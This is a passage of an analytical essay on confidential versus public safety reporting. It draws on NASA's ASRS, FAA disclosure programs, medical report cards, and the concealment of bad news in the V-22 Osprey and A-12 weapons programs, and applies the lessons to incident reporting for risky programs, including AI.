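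In May 2025 NASA (2025) invited public comments on ASRS by July 7. Some pilots feared that cuts would follow, and Dyer urged them in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* to write in support. Wiles reported in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that AOPA had heard the review was routine. US law generally requires such a review at least every three years for federal programs that collect data from the public. NASA received 640 comments and summarised them as overwhelmingly supportive, which is unsurprising because pilots' publications had asked their readers to respond. The agency then sought renewal for a system with "no foreseeable end-date", and ASRS was still operating when it turned 50 in April 2026.

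### From no blame to just culture

The waiver was originally much broader. One timely report protected everyone involved in an event, and the FAA stopped investigating once it learned that a report existed. In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only the confidentiality. Bond said that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. Bond also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

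Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed how much of this the waiver had caused. About 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, and Burton attributed another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Bond also maintained that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports. That was a more serious objection, because if the FAA learned nothing from the reports, they did not justify losing even a few enforcement cases. The Las Vegas case is evidence against Bond's claim, but one case is not enough to establish how often the reports contained something new.

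The two sides compromised, and since July 1979 the waiver has covered only the person who files. The FAA now completes its investigation and may record a violation, which counts against the reporter next time. Reynard saw general agreement that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended the program.

The principle of just culture is to protect people who report their errors unless they were reckless. The reasoning is that neither colleagues nor the public will support a scheme that excuses recklessness. Even the FAA's 1975 program did not protect reporters whatever they had done. The psychologist James Reason, who helped to popularise the term "just culture" in the 1990s, suggested asking whether a similarly qualified person might have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing the person involved will probably not prevent the next error.

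Protected reporting still requires someone to decide which acts were honest mistakes. For ASRS reporters, the FAA, which pilots distrusted in 1975, makes that decision first, although reporters can appeal to the NTSB and then to the courts. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a federal appeals court used a cup of coffee to explain the word "inadvertent". Someone who turns suddenly and spills the coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table has made a choice, even if they did not want it to spill. Many cockpit errors, such as skipping a check under time pressure, fall between these two examples.

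European law gives the first decision to the employer, which must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Each country also names a body that hears complaints from employees who think their employer has broken the protection, and prosecutors apply criminal law separately. In both systems, reporters must guess before filing how someone else will classify the act, which brings back some of the fear that the protection was meant to remove.

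### A pilot's licence and a program's future

A mechanic can report a fault to ASRS with complete personal protection and still help to ground the aircraft. NASA notes in its renewal statement that ASRS reports come "from individuals and not business entities", and the FAA waives a person's fine or suspension. The FAA also commits to correcting the defects that reports reveal, and it can ground aircraft and engines immediately. Of the 1,556 alerts NASA counts for 2014 to 2023, 357 concerned aircraft systems, avionics or engines.

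Immunity removes the engineer's personal penalty for reporting, but it does not change c, the chance in the earlier model that a report ends the program. The aviation industry can tolerate this because if the FAA grounds one type of aircraft, the others keep flying, and few pilots or mechanics depend on a single type for their whole career. An engineer's career may depend entirely on one experimental program.

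*Nuclear Power Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Newton, 1986) examined for the US nuclear regulator whether ASRS could be adapted to power plants. The proposed system offered individual workers anonymity and conditional waivers. Finlayson and Newton recognized that companies have their own worries, and they assessed reduced sanctions against utilities as a separate incentive.

To protect an organisation, a regulator would first have to promise not to fine a company that promptly reports and repairs a fault. The FAA already invites aircraft manufacturers and the holders of design approvals to disclose apparent violations through its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). But a company that escapes a fine can still face a lawsuit or bad publicity. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) examined programs in which airlines analyse their own flight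 data, and dealt separately with enforcement, freedom-of-information requests and the disclosure of documents in civil lawsuits. Legislators would have to address all three, because protection from one leaves the company exposed to the others.

The organisation would also need a promise from whoever can end the program, which is the hardest part to get. The FAA could promise not to penalise pilots because it imposed the penalties itself. But a new weapon or vehicle may depend on a legislature, a customer and several investors, and a regulator cannot bind any of them.

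Even if they all agreed, they could not responsibly promise never to cancel. The FAA could correct the Las Vegas procedure without punishing any pilot, but if a report shows that engineers cannot make a robot's gun safe, the right response is to end the program. A sponsor could still promise to pause the program and try to fix the problem before canceling, and not to treat the disclosure itself as a reason to cancel. Exclusions like those in ASRS, for late reports and deliberate violations, would keep a company from using the promise to escape the consequences of recklessness. Some proposed safe harbors for AI developers include some of these terms.

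Supporters of the ASRS model can reply that confidentiality already protects organisations. NASA removes the identity of companies as well as people, so newspapers cannot use the reports to attack a particular airline. The aviation organisations wanted this protection from the beginning, and agreed to recommend ASRS to their members only after the FAA accepted the removal of airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database.

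This works well in an industry with dozens of similar airlines. It would have done little for SWORDS, because the Army had sent no other armed ground robot to war and any reader could have guessed which one a report described. Confidentiality also conflicts with repair, since whoever fixes a fault has to know which machine has it. ASRS no longer hides aircraft models completely, and its staff have searched the database for Boeing 737 slat problems at the FAA's request. Removing names can therefore protect a program from the press and competitors, but much less from a sponsor or regulator who needs the details and can shut the program down.

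NASA also warns that a company running its own reporting system may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor, and gives this as a reason for an independent body to collect the reports. But most ASRS reports now arrive through the airlines, so NASA partly depends on companies to pass on what their staff have told them. Accascina proposes keeping AI incident reports confidential but making the lessons public. The company involved could correct errors, but it would not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe.

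## The case for public accountability

Confidential reporting requires the public to trust whoever holds the reports. Supporters of public accountability think that trust is often misplaced, especially where other checks on an organisation are weak. The American group Consumers Union argued in *To Err is Human – To Delay is Deadly* (Consumer Reports, 2009) that the courts give injured patients limited compensation and that regulators oversee health care inadequately, leaving public reporting as "perhaps the only effective accountability measure we have".

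Four separate arguments support public accountability. People exposed to a risk are entitled to know about it, penalties deter carelessness, outsiders can check whether an organisation has fixed a fault, and some programs ought to end but are unlikely to if nobody knows about their failures. A reporting rule can satisfy one of these arguments without satisfying the others.

### The right to know

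In January 2009 geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the pilots landed in the Hudson River. The Associated Press then asked the FAA for its database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which held more than 100,000 voluntary reports. FAA officials promised the data within days, but in March the agency proposed to keep it secret. Congressman Brad Miller objected that "whether the public should worry is for the public to decide, not FAA" (*FAA wants bird strike records confidential*, Lawrence Journal-World).

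The FAA replied that it had assured people the public would not see their reports, and that it feared they would stop reporting if raw data made them look bad. It also argued in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) that comparisons between airports would mislead because some report more thoroughly than others. An airport that recorded every dead bird would look more dangerous than one that recorded almost nothing.

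The secrecy proposal lasted about a month. Most of the 47 public comments opposed it, according to the FAA's notice of withdrawal (2009), and the NTSB (2009) argued that outsiders needed all the data to analyse the problem. The FAA put the whole database online in April. Mike Begier, who coordinated the government's airport wildlife program, told FlightGlobal (2009), "We thought when the database went public, people might stop reporting." Instead, reports for the first half of the year rose from 2,466 in 2008 to 3,493 in 2009. The full-year count rose from 7,638 to 9,509 and had reached 22,372 by 2024, according to *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025).

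Publication did not cause the collapse in reporting that the FAA had feared, but it probably did not cause the rise either. Reports were already up in January, February and March, before the database opened, and the Hudson landing had drawn attention to bird strikes. Bird populations were also growing, so the share of strikes that people report is a better measure than the number of reports. That share rose from an estimated 42% in 2004–08 to 47% in 2009–13, according to Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), which credits the FAA's outreach. Bird strikes also seldom embarrass anyone, so a later section covers a harder test in Danish aviation, where the law on public access to reports of pilots' own mistakes changed.

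Polls support a right to know, though perhaps less firmly than they appear to. In a 2004 American survey published in KFF's *Consumers' Experiences with Patient Safety and Quality Information Survey* (2006), 63% wanted hospitals' reports of serious errors released to the public and 31% wanted them kept confidential. But the question began "Assuming that medical errors are reported", so respondents did not have to consider whether publication would reduce reporting.

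### Penalties and bad publicity

Some members of the committee that wrote the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American report on medical error, thought that liability "serves a legitimate role in holding people responsible for their actions". An organisation that faces no consequences for its faults has less reason to prevent them. Workplace safety provides good evidence that such punishment works, though the punishment there was bad publicity.

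In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. David Michaels, who ran the agency, hoped the releases would serve "educational and deterrent purposes" for other companies nearby, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

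The economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff to measure the effect. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA sends local newspapers a press release only about the first. Johnson's 2017 draft compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of each. After a press release, those neighbours had 73% fewer violations, and fewer of them had accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection. In the published version, *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

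Compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, whether or not the workplace itself was unionised. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of what their workers would do with the information. Publicity may therefore do little when the people at risk cannot put pressure on the organisation. Civilians who live near an armed robot, for example, cannot switch to a competitor as airline passengers can.

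OSHA's inspectors also found the violations on their own, so an employer could not avoid a press release by failing to report. If a developer is the only one who knows about a near miss, publicity becomes a punishment for reporting it as well as for the fault. In the earlier model, a penalty makes reporting more attractive if it is for concealment and less attractive if it results from the report. Troyen Brennan, a doctor and lawyer at Harvard, made a similar objection to the Institute of Medicine in *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, predicting that doctors would equate "error" with "negligence" and become more secretive to avoid malpractice claims.

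Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that AI companies already avoid writing down the harms their products cause because plaintiffs could obtain the documents in lawsuits. McGregor proposes that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but it would also leave injured people with less evidence, which supporters of accountability object to.

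### Southwest Airlines and the unchecked repair

A report is useful only if somebody acts on it. McGiffert of Consumers Union, in the group's *Medicare Study*, dismissed confidential reporting of medical harm as a "tired and worn out path" and argued that "public reporting is what drives change". The Southwest Airlines case is strong evidence that a company and its regulator can fail to act when nobody else is watching.

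In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections, and told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline the next day. The FAA requires airlines to ground such aircraft at once, but the inspector did not ground the 46 affected, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

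The inspector instead encouraged Southwest to use the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which spares an airline a penalty if it reports a violation and corrects the underlying cause. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19. Southwest said it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but some were still flying. In the eight days after the airline first told the FAA, the overdue aircraft made 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. Several stopped more than once at airports where they could have been inspected. When Southwest inspected the overdue aircraft, it found cracks in five.

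Two other FAA inspectors, Boutris and Peters, objected. One had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance with safety orders as early as 2003. In 2006 he began urging the FAA to review the airline's whole system for following them, which it had not done since 1999. After he spoke up about the overdue aircraft, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. Nobody substantiated it, but the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. The manager of the FAA office said the principal inspector had attributed the complaint to a Southwest representative. The principal inspector, who admitted letting the aircraft fly, was merely moved to another office.

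By April 2007, the FAA had found through internal reviews that the principal inspector was complicit, yet it took no enforcement action against the airline until November. Boutris and Peters asked for whistleblower protection, and a House committee took up their case. According to AIN (2008), the committee's chairman, James Oberstar, accused the FAA of a "cozy relationship" with the airline and put the number of aircraft at 117 because he included 70 overdue for a rudder inspection. Since 2003, an FAA "customer service initiative" had treated airlines as the agency's customers. At the hearing in April 2008, Peters said the customer was "the person sitting in the seat", The Washington Times (2008) reported.

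In March 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty for 59,791 flights by the overdue aircraft. The chief executive of Southwest Airlines said the news came as a surprise, because the company had reported the problem voluntarily and agreed on a solution with the FAA. The two sides settled on March 2, 2009 (AIN, 2009). Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million, and a further $7.5 million if it failed to make 13 safety improvements, according to AviationPros.

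The inspector general made eight recommendations, and the FAA accepted six in full. An FAA manager now had to approve each disclosure, and a senior airline official had to sign it. Inspectors had to consider whether an airline was reporting the same violation again. The FAA also began writing a rule to make former inspectors wait two years before representing an airline they had inspected. Southwest's compliance manager had moved there from the FAA in two weeks, after working under the same principal inspector. The agency refused to rotate its supervising inspectors, citing the cost and the burden on their families. It also offered a new internal reporting channel instead of an independent body to investigate employees' concerns, and the inspector general called that substitution unacceptable. A separate review team made 13 recommendations, some about voluntary disclosure, and one of its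 members described the team's work in AeroSafety World (2008).

Southwest reported the violation a day after discovering it, so the promise of leniency may have worked as intended, but the FAA then failed to make good use of the report. The program's rules required a comprehensive repair before the FAA waived a penalty. Yet Southwest had violated four safety orders eight times since December 2006, and the FAA had kept accepting its disclosures. One inspector could both accept and close a disclosure without a manager reviewing either decision.

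The Southwest case is strong evidence against letting a regulator forgive a company without checking the repair. It is much less relevant to ASRS, because NASA does not supervise airlines. The inspectors who objected needed protection more than anyone else in the case, and the FAA failed to protect them.

Supporters of confidentiality can also reply that someone other than the public could check repairs, and that a second office with access to confidential reports could have caught the overdue aircraft. But an internal FAA review did identify the problem, and the agency began examining Southwest's wider compliance only after the details became public.

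It is unclear how typical the case was. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* reports that an FAA audit of other airlines found 99% compliance with safety orders, although four carriers remained under investigation. Problems also recurred after the scandal. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes later findings that senior FAA officials interfered with the oversight of Southwest between 2018 and 2020, and that the airline had not properly certified 88 Boeing 737s it bought overseas.

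### Programs that ought to end

Some machines cannot be made safe, and some teams cannot run a dangerous program competently. Sponsors who never hear of the failures will keep funding these programs. Even sponsors who know may continue, because canceling means admitting a mistake, but it is harder for them to continue when the failures are public.

The best objection to public accountability is that the programs that most deserve to end have the most reason to hide their failures, so publication that depends on what programs volunteer will expose the honest ones first. This is a reason to collect evidence that programs do not control, as public review of gene therapy trials was partly meant to do, rather than to keep the evidence secret.

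New York State has collected this kind of evidence about heart surgery since the late 1980s. It records patients' medical histories and whether they die in hospital after an operation. NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality* explains that the state works out how many deaths to expect given how ill a hospital's patients were, and publishes how the actual number compares. Although a hospital can dispute the adjustment for illness, deaths are hard to conceal.

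After each release of New York's ratings of bypass surgeons, those with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice, according to *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006). Patients who chose a top performer were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter, yet good or bad results did not change a hospital's or surgeon's share of patients. In a 2011 survey reported in *Influence of Cardiac Surgeon Report Cards on Patient Referral*, New York cardiologists said they made little use of the ratings and rarely discussed them with patients. If publication pushed weak surgeons out, it probably did so through colleagues, employers or embarrassment. Some may have been close to retirement anyway.

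It is harder to say whether publication saved lives. States with report cards announced large falls in death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But *Cardiac Surgery Report Cards* (2001) warns that the hospitals' own quality programs, rather than publicity, may have caused the falls, and a hospital can run such a program in confidence.

Publication also gave surgeons a reason to refuse the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues argued in 2003 that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania harmed care by limiting these patients' access to surgery. Many Pennsylvania surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severe cases. A later review, *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (2017), concludes that such avoidance "undoubtedly exists" but its extent is uncertain. The evidence is more convincing for cardiologists who treat blocked arteries without open surgery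 than for surgeons. Doctors avoid these patients because they do not trust the state's risk adjustment to account for the most critical cases.

Avoidance does not always hurt patients. Shahian and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, suggest that some of its consequences might even benefit them. The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes* reports that Joynt and colleagues found no difference in overall deaths among heart patients between states with and without public reporting. This eases the concern about harm but will disappoint anyone who expected public reporting to save many lives.

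The New York evidence suggests that publicity made doctors more guarded about whom they treated, because they could not hide the results, and may also have made surgery safer. A company judged on its published accident rate could similarly keep its robots away from difficult conditions. If it were judged on its published number of near misses instead, it could stop recording them.

### How much to publish

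Governments can publish every report with names attached, publish what they learned without naming anyone, or publish only totals. Around 2011, according to Infection Control Today, 26 American states required hospitals to report certain errors, but only 10 published figures for each hospital, while the other 16 released statewide totals.

| What is published | Right to know | Deterrence | Checking repairs | Ending bad programs |
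|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every report, with names | Satisfied | Strong, but it also punishes reporting | Satisfied if follow-up inspections are included | Satisfied if the program reports honestly |
| Findings without names | Partly, since people learn of the danger but not whether they face it | Weak | Only by someone who has the names | Rarely, unless readers can guess the program |
| Totals only | Barely | Almost none | Not possible | Not possible for a single program |

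Publishing only totals protects reporters best, but the public learns little from them about how safe anyone is. Findings without names are more useful. Passengers in 2007 could have learned from them that an airline was flying aircraft overdue for crack inspections, but not which airline. Even publishing Southwest's disclosure in full would not have been enough, because the airline claimed to be complying. Outsiders would have needed the maintenance records or a later inspection report to check that claim.

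A government may also be unable to limit disclosure to the level it promised. New York first released its heart-surgery results in 1990 with hospitals numbered instead of named. The names came out the next day, and a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act led to the release of figures for individual surgeons within a few years, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*. The FAA promised secrecy to people who reported bird strikes before it had the legal power to keep that promise. People who report incidents have good reason to discount a promise of confidentiality that isn't backed by law.

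The Institute of Medicine's committee recommended mandatory reporting of deaths and serious harm, and voluntary reporting of lesser errors and near misses. Voluntary reports usually stay confidential and bring no fine. The National Academies' edition of the same chapter says the two systems should operate separately. This arrangement puts the most pressure on hospitals to report events that are hard to hide, and protects reporters who may be the only people who know what happened. It is less suited to a new and dangerous program, because near misses may be the only warning that the program should end before somebody dies.

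## Weapons programs: did the threat of cancellation lead to concealment?

Weapons programs are a likely place to find concealment because a single government usually pays for each one and can end it, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from checking its progress. The clearest evidence comes from the V-22 Osprey program, where a squadron commander was recorded on tape telling Marines that they had to falsify records because the program was in danger.

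### The Osprey tape

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The first Bush administration canceled it in December 1989 because of its cost, but Congress kept funding it and the program recovered, according to CBS News' *Osprey Officer Backs Out*. By 2000 the Marine Corps wanted approval to build 360 Ospreys for nearly $30 billion. CBS News' *Top Marines In Osprey Cover-Up?* (2001) reported that the Corps first had to show that at least 75% of the squadron's aircraft were "mission capable", or able to fly on a given day.

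Two Ospreys crashed while the Pentagon was considering that decision. The first killed 19 Marines in Arizona on April 8, 2000, and the second killed four in North Carolina on December 11. Investigators blamed pilot error for the first crash and a combination of factors, including a hydraulic failure, for the second. The Marine Corps grounded the aircraft and asked to delay the production decision, and cancellation became a real possibility.

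On January 12, 2001, the Navy Secretary's office received an audiotape and an unsigned letter from someone who claimed to be an Osprey mechanic. The letter alleged that for more than two years the squadron had been recording aircraft as fully mission capable when they could not fly, according to News On 6's *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001). On the tape, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Fred Leberman explained to his squadron why "we need to lie or manipulate the data". He said "this program is in jeopardy", according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* (2001). A mechanic on the tape worried that the way they now had to work made it easy to miss something.

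Leberman replied that the recording took his comments out of context and that nobody's safety had suffered. The Marine Corps relieved him of command. Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, who headed Marine aviation, denied that anyone had pressed commanders for better figures. When a reporter asked him whether the false data were an attempt to save the program from cancellation, he answered "Absolutely not", according to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing*. McCorkle compared the allegation to a taxi owner claiming that 80% of the cabs are running when only 70% are, which makes the owner look better but doesn't put an unsafe cab on the road.

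The commandant of the Marine Corps passed the case to the Defense Department's inspector general to avoid any appearance of bias. The inspector general's staff conducted 700 interviews and examined more than 219,000 emails. They concluded that Leberman had falsified records because he perceived pressure from his superiors, but found no evidence that any senior officer had ordered or suggested the falsification. A few other officers knew about it and did nothing.

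The inspector general dated the falsification from December 20, 2000, to January 11, 2001. It began nine days after the second crash, which is consistent with a fear that the accidents would end the program, and too late to have caused either crash. The fleet was grounded throughout those three weeks, so no one could have flown in an unsafe aircraft because of the false entries, but they could have misled officials deciding whether to buy more.

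These dates conflict with the letter's claim of two years of deception, but they do not explain an earlier discrepancy in the reported readiness rates. On November 21, Brigadier General James Amos emailed McCorkle that only 26.7% of Ospreys had been mission capable in early November. Amos called this a "bad story" and wanted it "close-held". Nine days later he told reporters that the rate for the first 13 days of November was 73.2%. Handwritten squadron logs obtained by CBS News showed a rate of 38% for the same period. Amos stood by all his numbers and attributed the difference to new software.

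The Marine Corps charged eight men, but not Amos or McCorkle. Leberman received a punitive letter of reprimand for dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer, but a general cleared him of making false official statements. Colonel James Schleining, who commanded the aircraft group, also received a punitive letter of reprimand because he should have known. A captain was found in violation but not punished, and the other five were cleared, according to AIN's *Officers found liable in Marine Osprey inquiry*.

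### What the Osprey case can prove

The tape is unusually good evidence of motive because Leberman gave his reason to his own Marines before any investigation began. But the records he falsified concerned readiness, not near misses. An officer who inflates a readiness rate might also hide a near miss, though the inspector general's published findings describe no such concealment.

Without the tape, the false records would be weak evidence of fear of cancellation, because Marine squadrons often misreported readiness when their aircraft faced no such threat. Defense Daily's *US Marine Aviation Commanders Failing to Report Accurate Readiness Rates* describes a later audit in which nine of ten squadrons, flying the long-established F/A-18 fighter and CH-53E helicopter, filed inaccurate readiness reports. Osprey squadrons also filed incomplete or inaccurate reports between fiscal years 2009 and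 2011, after the aircraft had entered service. The inspector general blamed poor training and a lack of checking, according to POGO's *Recent Watchdog Reports Call into Question V-22 Safety*.

Leberman probably overestimated how much a bad readiness figure could hurt the program. The Pentagon knew about the crashes and the falsified records when it decided in 2001 to continue the program. It redesigned part of the aircraft, tested it more fully and limited production in the meantime.

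### Known hazards that stayed unrepaired

The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) oversees the engineering of the Osprey, which the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy fly. It began a review of the aircraft in September 2023, after three accidents killed 12 people within 18 months. Two months later an Osprey's gearbox failed off Japan, and eight more people died. The review, published in December 2025, found that the program's risks were "often identified but not actively worked to closure", according to The Air Current. Of the 12 most serious accidents in the previous four years, seven involved part failures that the program had already identified as major problems but had not addressed, The Cipher Brief reports.

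The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published its own review on the same day. Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, told Congress that the Osprey program office had identified 79 safety risks since 2010 and that 34 remained unresolved in June 2025. Six of the 34 were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years.

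Engineers had evidently noticed these hazards and reported them to the program office, so a lack of reporting inside the program was not the main failure. But investigators of the crash off Japan found that the office had not told the services about its earlier assessments of gearbox risks, which might have led the services to change their guidance and training. The manufacturing flaw in the gear dated from 2006, but the office did not formally assess it until four months after the crash, according to The Cipher Brief.

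Officials told GAO that some repairs went unfunded because priorities shifted, that others posed hard engineering problems, and that the program office and flying units communicated poorly. GAO's list of reasons did not include fear of cancellation. Officials might not volunteer that motive, but it is also implausible because a 2018 Marine Corps plan had the Osprey flying until at least 2060. Like the Southwest Airlines case, the reviews therefore support the argument for outside checks on repairs more than the argument that fear stops people from reporting.

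An unnamed government source who works with the Osprey fleet complained to The Cipher Brief that people treat every Osprey incident, however minor, as more proof that the aircraft is dangerous, while a helicopter crash that killed five soldiers "barely made the news". If so, the Osprey's managers may still dislike publicity even though they no longer expect cancellation. Newsday reported that the Navy did not answer questions about whether it had held anyone accountable for the delays.

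### The A-12 and the analysts nobody believed

The A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, was canceled before its first flight, so there was no accident to hide. The bad news was about cost, delay and weight, and the Navy's inquiry traced where people stopped passing that news on.

In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop the A-12 under a contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the companies had to pay any costs above that. Captain Lawrence Elberfeld managed the program for the Navy, and Debbie D'Angelo was his lead cost analyst. IMA, an association of management accountants, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) describe how the analysts' estimates diverged from the program's reports.

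| Period | What analysts estimated | What the program reported |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1989 | $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion at worst (D'Angelo) | $4.12 billion |
| Summer 1989 | More than $5 billion (D'Angelo) | $4.415 billion |
| Autumn 1989 | At least $500 million over the ceiling (Pentagon comptroller's office) | A figure below D'Angelo's |
| Spring 1990 | At least $1 billion over the ceiling (Gary Christle, Pentagon cost analyst) | "On track" |

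Part of the gap came from office routine. In her written report, D'Angelo had to give the lowest estimate that the standard method could produce, even when she thought a higher one was more accurate. Her supervisor told the inquiry that this gave the program manager "maximum flexibility in representing his program". Elberfeld said he had information that the contractors' performance would improve, and he may have believed it. The inquiry found that he had made errors of judgment, but it supported his claim that he had repeatedly told superiors about major challenges.

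Secrecy made the estimates harder to check. Tom Hafer, the comptroller's analyst, visited a McDonnell Douglas plant in August 1989 and found that the company had finished fewer than half the tools it needed to start production. The program office made him come in to read the answers to his written questions and didn't let him take notes. D'Angelo could show him the data but had orders not to discuss them, so she gave a slight nod, which he took for agreement. The comptroller later withdrew Hafer's draft warning after Elberfeld and more senior officials opposed it.

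In December 1989, the month the administration canceled the Osprey, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four other aircraft, including the A-12. Navy officials had good reason to think he might cancel the A-12 too. D'Angelo had instructions to give the review's cost analyst only the official figures. When the analyst asked whether other estimates existed, D'Angelo said they did, but didn't offer them, and the analyst didn't ask to see them.

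Christle gained access to the data on March 26, 1990, and found the billion-dollar overrun within a day. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) gives an account from inside Christle's office of what happened next. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had asked Navy and company managers to tell him about any "storm clouds on the horizon". He heard Christle's estimate on April 4 but considered him "a new kid on the block" when it came to the A-12. Betti then called the two companies. General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas denied there would be any. On April 26, Cheney told Congress that the program was in good shape.

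The strongest evidence of deliberate withholding comes from the following month. On May 4 the contractors told Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. He told his superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, and recommended briefing Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, candidly. Calvert refused to take Cann a problem without a solution because "he may give me a solution I may not like". He had Elberfeld cut the briefing to a two-page paper, which somebody then shortened to one page. Finally, Calvert told him to leave the paper behind. Elberfeld attended a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft and did not mention the likely overrun.

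The Navy ordered those aircraft on May 31 for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors formally announced the overrun, the delay and the aircraft's failure to meet some specifications, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). Marinovic and Varas's model predicts that firms will release delayed bad news just before a fixed deadline. In this case the bad news came out one day after a funding decision, though one case is not enough to refute the model.

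### Why the bad news stopped

Calvert's remark shows that he wanted to keep Cann from making a decision, but not which decision he feared. Cann might have canceled the aircraft, renegotiated the contract or postponed the purchase. Abba writes that an admiral suppressed the cost figures to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next step. The Navy Secretary later faulted Elberfeld's superiors for focusing only on "the perceived interests of the program". Both descriptions are consistent with fear of cancellation, though neither is as explicit as the Osprey tape.

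The contractors also had a reason to be optimistic that didn't depend on the threat of the A-12's cancellation. The Navy paid them in instalments as the work progressed, and it would have paid less if they had forecast an overrun. Both companies needed the cash after cuts in defense spending.

Officials also had little reason to follow the example of the people who gave accurate warnings. According to IMA, congressional investigators said D'Angelo and Hafer both received lower performance ratings. The Pentagon moved Hafer to missile programs, and D'Angelo left for the public health service. Christle received a medal, but his superiors supported him and he worked outside the Navy.

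The officers who withheld information also damaged their own careers. The Navy forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another, Betti resigned, and Elberfeld lost his post. Abba reported in January 1991 that the Navy Secretary had kept Elberfeld on the promotion list for admiral, but according to IMA's later account, the Secretary denied the promotion.

Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991. By then the aircraft was at least $1 billion over budget, 18 months late and 8,000 pounds too heavy. These problems alone might have led him to cancel it, but his spokesman said a dominant factor was that nobody could tell Cheney the aircraft's final cost. Officials had withheld their estimates to protect the program, which gave him less reason to believe any new estimate.

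### How general is the pattern?

According to Christensen, in *SCI based EAC Upper Bound to Final Cost*, the Navy lawyer who led the A-12 inquiry, Chester Paul Beach, thought other programs probably had similar problems because an "abiding cultural problem" suppressed realistic estimates. A later study, *Cost overrun optimism* (Christensen, 1994), supports his view of the estimates. It found that forecast overruns were lower than final ones throughout the contracts' lives, regardless of service, weapon type or contract type. But the study does not separate programs threatened with cancellation from secure ones, and a low forecast may be an honest mistake.

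GAO's *Better Support of Weapon System Program Managers Needed to Improve Outcomes* (2005), which drew on a survey of program managers, found that programs had an incentive to "suppress bad news". It attributed this largely to continual competition for funding. The Pentagon started more programs than it could afford, so managers had to defend their budgets against one another every year. An honest estimate could reduce a program's funding even if nobody proposed canceling it.

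This annual contest describes what most managers face better than the threat of sudden cancellation does. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) observed that the Pentagon usually responded to bad test results by spending more time and money, and rarely by terminating the program. But a failed test could still make a program look like an easy target for cuts. GAO called this a "penalty environment" and found that managers had reasons to postpone difficult tests and limit communication about the results.

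Postponing a test is safer for a manager than hiding a failure, which breaks a rule and may be caught. If the test is never run, the manager has nothing to report. This is deliberate non-detection rather than under-reporting. GAO noted that ignorance about a key technology could be better for a program seeking money than knowing that the technology had a problem. Protecting people who report problems would not uncover a fault that nobody had looked for.

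The DarkStar reconnaissance drone shows how this can happen without any falsified record. The Pentagon gave its developers two years and $106 million to prove that it was useful. To stay within those limits, they skipped tests of various subsystems, reasoning that many parts were off the shelf. After the first flight, testers questioned whether the drone was stable enough to fly, but managers overruled them to stay on schedule, and the drone then crashed. The Pentagon spent twice the planned time and money redesigning and retesting it before ending the program.

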